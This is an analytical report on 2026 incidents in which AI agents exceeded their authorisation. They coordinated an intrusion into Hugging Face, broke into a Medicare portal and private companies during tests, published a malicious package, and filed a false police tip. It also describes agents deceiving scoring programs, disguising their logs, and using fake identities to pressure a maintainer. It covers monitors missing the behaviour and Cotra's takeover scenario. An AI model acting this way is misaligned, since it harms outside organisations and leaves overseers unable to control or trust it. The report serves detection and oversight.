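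The biggest drop in activity came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they don't know what. The remaining agents continued for more than a day.

### What the agents got wrong

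The agents did not need the attack to pass the test. Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. Within four hours another had confirmed that it worked, Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers on the first night.

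The agents spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and most of them joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the check worked. They also tried to disguise the records of their actions, apparently to deceive the scoring program and only rarely to deceive people.

The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that this was the general belief until the independent investigation came out. In the sample of 100 agents, the labelling software classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scoring and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Both accounts are therefore partly right, though the independent one fits more of the evidence.

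The group also wasted a lot of effort. The first coordinator complained about duplicated work. Agents overwrote each other's files, as copies of Claude did in the early minutes of the Bun port, and one accused an unknown colleague of being reckless or malicious. A project to replace the impossible tasks with easier ones failed during the period the investigators studied. Other agents tried to predict when their computers would restart, but they found patterns in too little data and were wrong. One volunteer ran a risky test and never came back, and the others warned against repeating it. Wijk and colleagues can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents.

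The agents found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them with the scoring, but the company still had to contain an intrusion and replace credentials. As at PocketOS, agents with poor judgment still did harm. Their poor judgment was the reason for the attack, and they were competent enough at each technical step to carry it out.

### Limits that may not hold elsewhere

Neither report describes lasting destruction at Hugging Face. The agents copied data and created new processes, but they did not wipe databases or demand money. This seems to reflect their aims more than their abilities, as with the agent that chose not to delete servers. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more damage.

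The agents also ran without the protections that OpenAI's customers get. In later experiments that it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make a model try to compromise systems outside its task more than a hundred times less often. It also found that an automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

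A hundredfold reduction would be a large improvement, but its effect on a group is hard to predict. Dividing 700 attackers by 100 gives seven. The true number might be zero, because most agents joined only after others had found a way in. It might also be higher than seven, because a single agent found both the first Hugging Face credentials and the first serious weakness, and hundreds more then joined. With tens of thousands of agents running, a safeguard has to stop nearly all of them from making that first discovery.

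The commentator Martin Alderson, cited in Willison (2026), observed that Hugging Face exists partly to run models and code that strangers upload. That gives an intruder many more ways in than most companies offer, so the same number of agents might have achieved less against a bank. But Hugging Face had invested in its defences and noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and many smaller companies would probably have done worse.

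### The cost of finding out what happened

Understanding the incident was slow and expensive. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used an estimated $400,000 worth of model usage there. That is about $300 per transcript and nearly four times the median loss in the employee fraud data. An outside victim or regulator would have to pay the full retail price.

The investigators needed the models because nobody could have read the evidence in time. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the messages were terse and full of private abbreviations. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check.

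The analysis was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an obviously deceptive act was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it would shield other agents. They did not catch it lying but are not confident they would have.

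This is close to the arrangement imagined at the end of the Barings discussion, in which one copy trades and another keeps the books. The investigators believe they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Their main numbers are fairly secure, since they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their data. Their claims about motives and how impressive the coordination was are weaker, because they depend more on what the analysis agents selected for them to see.

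The investigators' findings also depended on the access they got. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 280 transcripts it had selected, which it later estimated held only about 30% of the relevant activity. They received the nearly complete set on the third visit and substantially rewrote their report. If they had published after the first visit, they would have missed much of how the group worked.

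Hugging Face faced a similar problem during its own investigation and also used AI agents to go through its log. According to Platformer, it could not use the leading American models for its defence because their makers had restricted what the models would do in cybersecurity, so it used Chinese models instead. The attackers were American models with those restrictions switched off.

### Cotra's assessment and the replies

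A few days after the reports, Cotra wrote in a post that the attack felt to her like more than half of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover by AI. In those earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting group inside an AI company.

Cotra describes how that could grow into something worse. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. The company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled how it built the next models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. Cotra acknowledges that the July agents were not trying hard to hide from people. She worries that later agents will, in which case the July attack may be the clearest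 warning people get.

Some early commentators doubted the story. Alderson asked whether it was a runaway agent or a very bad marketing stunt, and Willison was puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed the attack. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, a commentary from July, pointed out that all the information came from companies with a stake in the story, that someone might simply have configured the system badly, and that the story made OpenAI's models look powerful. These doubts were sensible at the time, but the independent investigation has since answered most of them, because the investigators read the agents' own messages and reasoning. Human error did play a large part, as OpenAI's handling of the warnings shows, but that makes the company look worse.

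OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents to occur together, but its own report suggests that this combination is less rare. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, in training runs unrelated to hacking. Two of the early cases began with a missing file, a common problem in office work. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent as it trained the model. The unusual part was probably the hacking test with its safeguards off, but OpenAI runs such tests regularly.

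Another objection is that people describe the agents too much like humans. Words such as "sacrifice" and "collective" come from the agents' own messages, but a language model may produce them because people write that way in similar situations. An agent trying hard to complete its task might also find it useful to communicate, share tools and mislead a scoring program, even with no loyalty to other agents. This is a good reason to be careful about motives, but it has less bearing on the danger, because the assignments, the vetoes and the 41 compromised workers do not depend on what the agents felt.

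Redwood Research also argues that unauthorised coordination could do lasting harm even if models aim mostly to complete their immediate task. It could, for example, deeply compromise a company's security or spread bad behaviour to later models. The events of 19 July are a small example of how this might begin. Agents from a different model, working on their own test, benefited from what the July group had left behind, and this did not require any agent to have a long-term plan.

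Cotra's "more than half" is hard to evaluate because nobody has a scale for measuring such a distance. The incident supports the early steps of her argument. Agents cooperated in large numbers, took control of parts of their operator's infrastructure and obtained credentials for its monitoring tool. It supports the later steps much less. The agents were trying to pass a test, they depended on computing power that OpenAI was paying for, and the attack faded when their runs ended. In the first hours of 20 July, once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages. They shut down the last known version of the research model on 29 July.

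## Unauthorised access that was noticed late

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, and OpenAI took eleven and a half days to get the alert that led it to stop them. Several smaller incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for much longer. In most of them, the affected organisation learned about it only because an AI company told it, weeks or months later.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was working on an ordinary research question about medical spending. It lacked the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible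 for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted data or left itself a way back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident "very serious", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). He also said the agent had used three other government websites, including the Institute's, as any member of the public would. That is hard to reconcile with its attempt to get non-public data from the Institute's site, unless he meant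 only that it obtained nothing it shouldn't have.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it e-mailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The agency's handling took about five of the 88 days between the break-in and that confirmation. Anyone else who found the flaw during those 88 days could also have used it.

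Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breach "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. If the monitoring works as he described, having it earlier could have prevented most of the 12-week delay in the Medicare case, though a breach that doesn't trigger the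 alarm would still go unnoticed until somebody searched the records.

### Claude on the open internet

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April. The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

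In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

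Anthropic started the review on 23 July and identified the three cases the next day. It began contacting the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the unauthorised access.

The July search missed a fourth case. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and broke into another party's system. It read a user's personal information there, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic found this case only in August and disclosed it in September, with a longer analysis of the other three. In that analysis, Anthropic also reported that the model in the Opus 4.7 case had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July account did not mention.

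#### Whether the agents would have stopped themselves

In July Anthropic argued that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's run, one item at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly written this after about 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run, stronger hints that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour, but an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

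In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before a harmful action, and in 40% when it came three steps earlier. An instruction given at the start of a long run may therefore give operators much less protection than they expect.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's new monitoring also depends on reading agents' reasoning, so it might have a similar weakness.

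### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July one of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

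The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not specifically forbid submitting forms. Like the coding agents that did damage with permissions they already had, Claude didn't need to break into anything, because the form was open to the public.

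The tip ended up in spam and never reached the investigators, and officials did not explain why. If it had got through, detectives might have wasted time on it or looked into an innocent person who fitted the description. Tip lines, hospitals, courts and newspapers all have to accept messages from strangers, so an agent can reach them without hacking skills.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said the incidents in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". According to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, that report also describes a model that submitted forms on a government website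 when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

| Case | What happened and when | AI company noticed | Affected organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Break-in during a test, January | August | By September |
| Three other Claude models | Break-ins during tests, from April | 24 July | From 27 July |
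| Medicare portal | Break-in during a research task, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | False tip, 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of runs, which we need to work out how often agents do such things. In July 2026 the institute ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It left the internet connected and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In ten runs, or about 8%, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

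| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. There were therefore fewer than ten independent events, and the true rate could lie well outside the range of about 4–15% that ten in 122 independent runs would suggest. Finding nothing in 44 runs doesn't rule out misbehaviour by the other five models, since a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs would produce that result about one time in ten.

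In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed because the maintainer looked at the code and refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. Knight Capital's router could not have improvised this kind of deception.

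AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because of any technical barrier. AISI staff received an alert about unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, almost all of that time before staff knew about it.

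#### A much lower rate at Anthropic

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but most of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across runs where Claude could have got online, while AISI also counted attempts, in exercises where every agent was online from the start.

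Some of AISI's exercises were also faulty, and led the agent to believe it could only solve the task by exceeding its limits. Other agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve it properly. Mythos 5 may also misbehave unusually often. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, it took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Neither 8% nor one in 23,500 is a good estimate for an agent that processes invoices.

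### Slow agents and long delays

Mythos 5 was inefficient. It decided to publish its malicious package by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions but succeeded only at around the 1,400th. In between, it tried one e-mail provider after another and looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic says the runs in its four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so Mythos 5 took roughly 55 to 190 actions an hour. If its pace was steady, it spent between seven and 24 hours trying to publish the package.

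A supervisor watching in real time would have had at least most of a working day to stop the agent. No one was watching, so the agent's slowness and mistakes only delayed the harm.

The accounting formula from the first section can show the effect of late detection with invented numbers. Suppose a clumsy agent attempts ten harmful actions an hour and only 1% of them take effect. A supervisor who stops it after eight hours will probably find that no more than one attempt did any damage. If the agent runs for 54 days, about as long as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare breach, about 130 attempts take effect. An agent that works ten times as fast and succeeds 90% of the time does damage 900 times as fast, so it would do as much in less than an hour and a half.

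The agents in these cases ran for hours or days, not 54 days, and their runs often ended long before anyone noticed what they had done. Multiplying harm per hour by the delay before discovery would therefore overstate the damage from any one run, though the delay matters for other reasons.

One reason is that the operator keeps launching agents under the same faulty conditions. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a company that starts 1,000 runs a day would have about one every three and a half weeks. It could fix the fault and have no more if it noticed the first within a day, but it would have three or four if it took 12 weeks to notice. At AISI's rate, a company with ten such runs a day would have nearly 70 runs with unsanctioned actions in 12 weeks.

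Late detection also delays repairs. Stolen credentials, for example, work until somebody changes them. At Hugging Face and OpenAI, agents found credentials and kept using them to go further. The first victims in Anthropic's case had no reason to change theirs for up to four months.

### Reasons for doubt

The harm in all these cases was small. The Medicare agent saw aggregate statistics and file names. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new packages for danger. The most serious reported damage is probably the stolen and deleted records in the Opus 4.7 case. A sceptic could point out that all the incidents in this section together caused less disruption than a few minutes of the CrowdStrike outage.

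The conditions were also unusual. AISI and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that customers get, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that hacking tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. This argument fits the hacking tests well but the other two cases less well. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending and Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out web pages, which are jobs people give agents every day, though both agents were working in their developers' own tests or training.

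#### People go unnoticed too

People can also break rules undetected for a long time. The typical employee fraud lasts 12 months before anyone detects it, longer than any delay in this section. The comparison is rough, because employees have inside knowledge that an outside intruder lacks. But Claude got into the three organisations with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two that had noticed nothing would probably have missed a person who did the same.

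AI agents are in one way easier to catch than people, because an AI company can store a full record of every action its agents take and search it later. Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million transcripts and used Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that few serious break-ins remain undetected in those records, although Claude could have missed some if it shares the blind spots of the model it was reviewing.

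Ordinary companies may not keep such records. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a survey by Salt Security in which only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace everything an agent had done, and 17.5% could automatically stop one that behaved unexpectedly. Salt Security sells security products, so it has reason to publish worrying numbers, but even if the true shares were twice as high, only a quarter could consistently trace their agents' actions and about a third could stop them automatically.

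#### Counting only what people find

We can count only the incidents that somebody discovers and reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, the Hindustan Times reports. Agents may have misbehaved more often that summer, but more people were also using them, and more people were looking for incidents after the Hugging Face incident. We can't tell from the number of reports alone how much each of these contributed.

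METR documented 44 incidents in its study of four AI companies. It wants developers to log such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. A log would help most if it also recorded how many agents ran without trouble, as AISI's figures do.

The bias can make agents look more dangerous than they usually are, because dramatic incidents get attention, or less dangerous, because quiet ones may never become known. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of the cases described here by searching old records after a much larger attack alarmed them. A company that has not searched has nothing to report, so its lack of reports is very weak evidence about what its agents have done.
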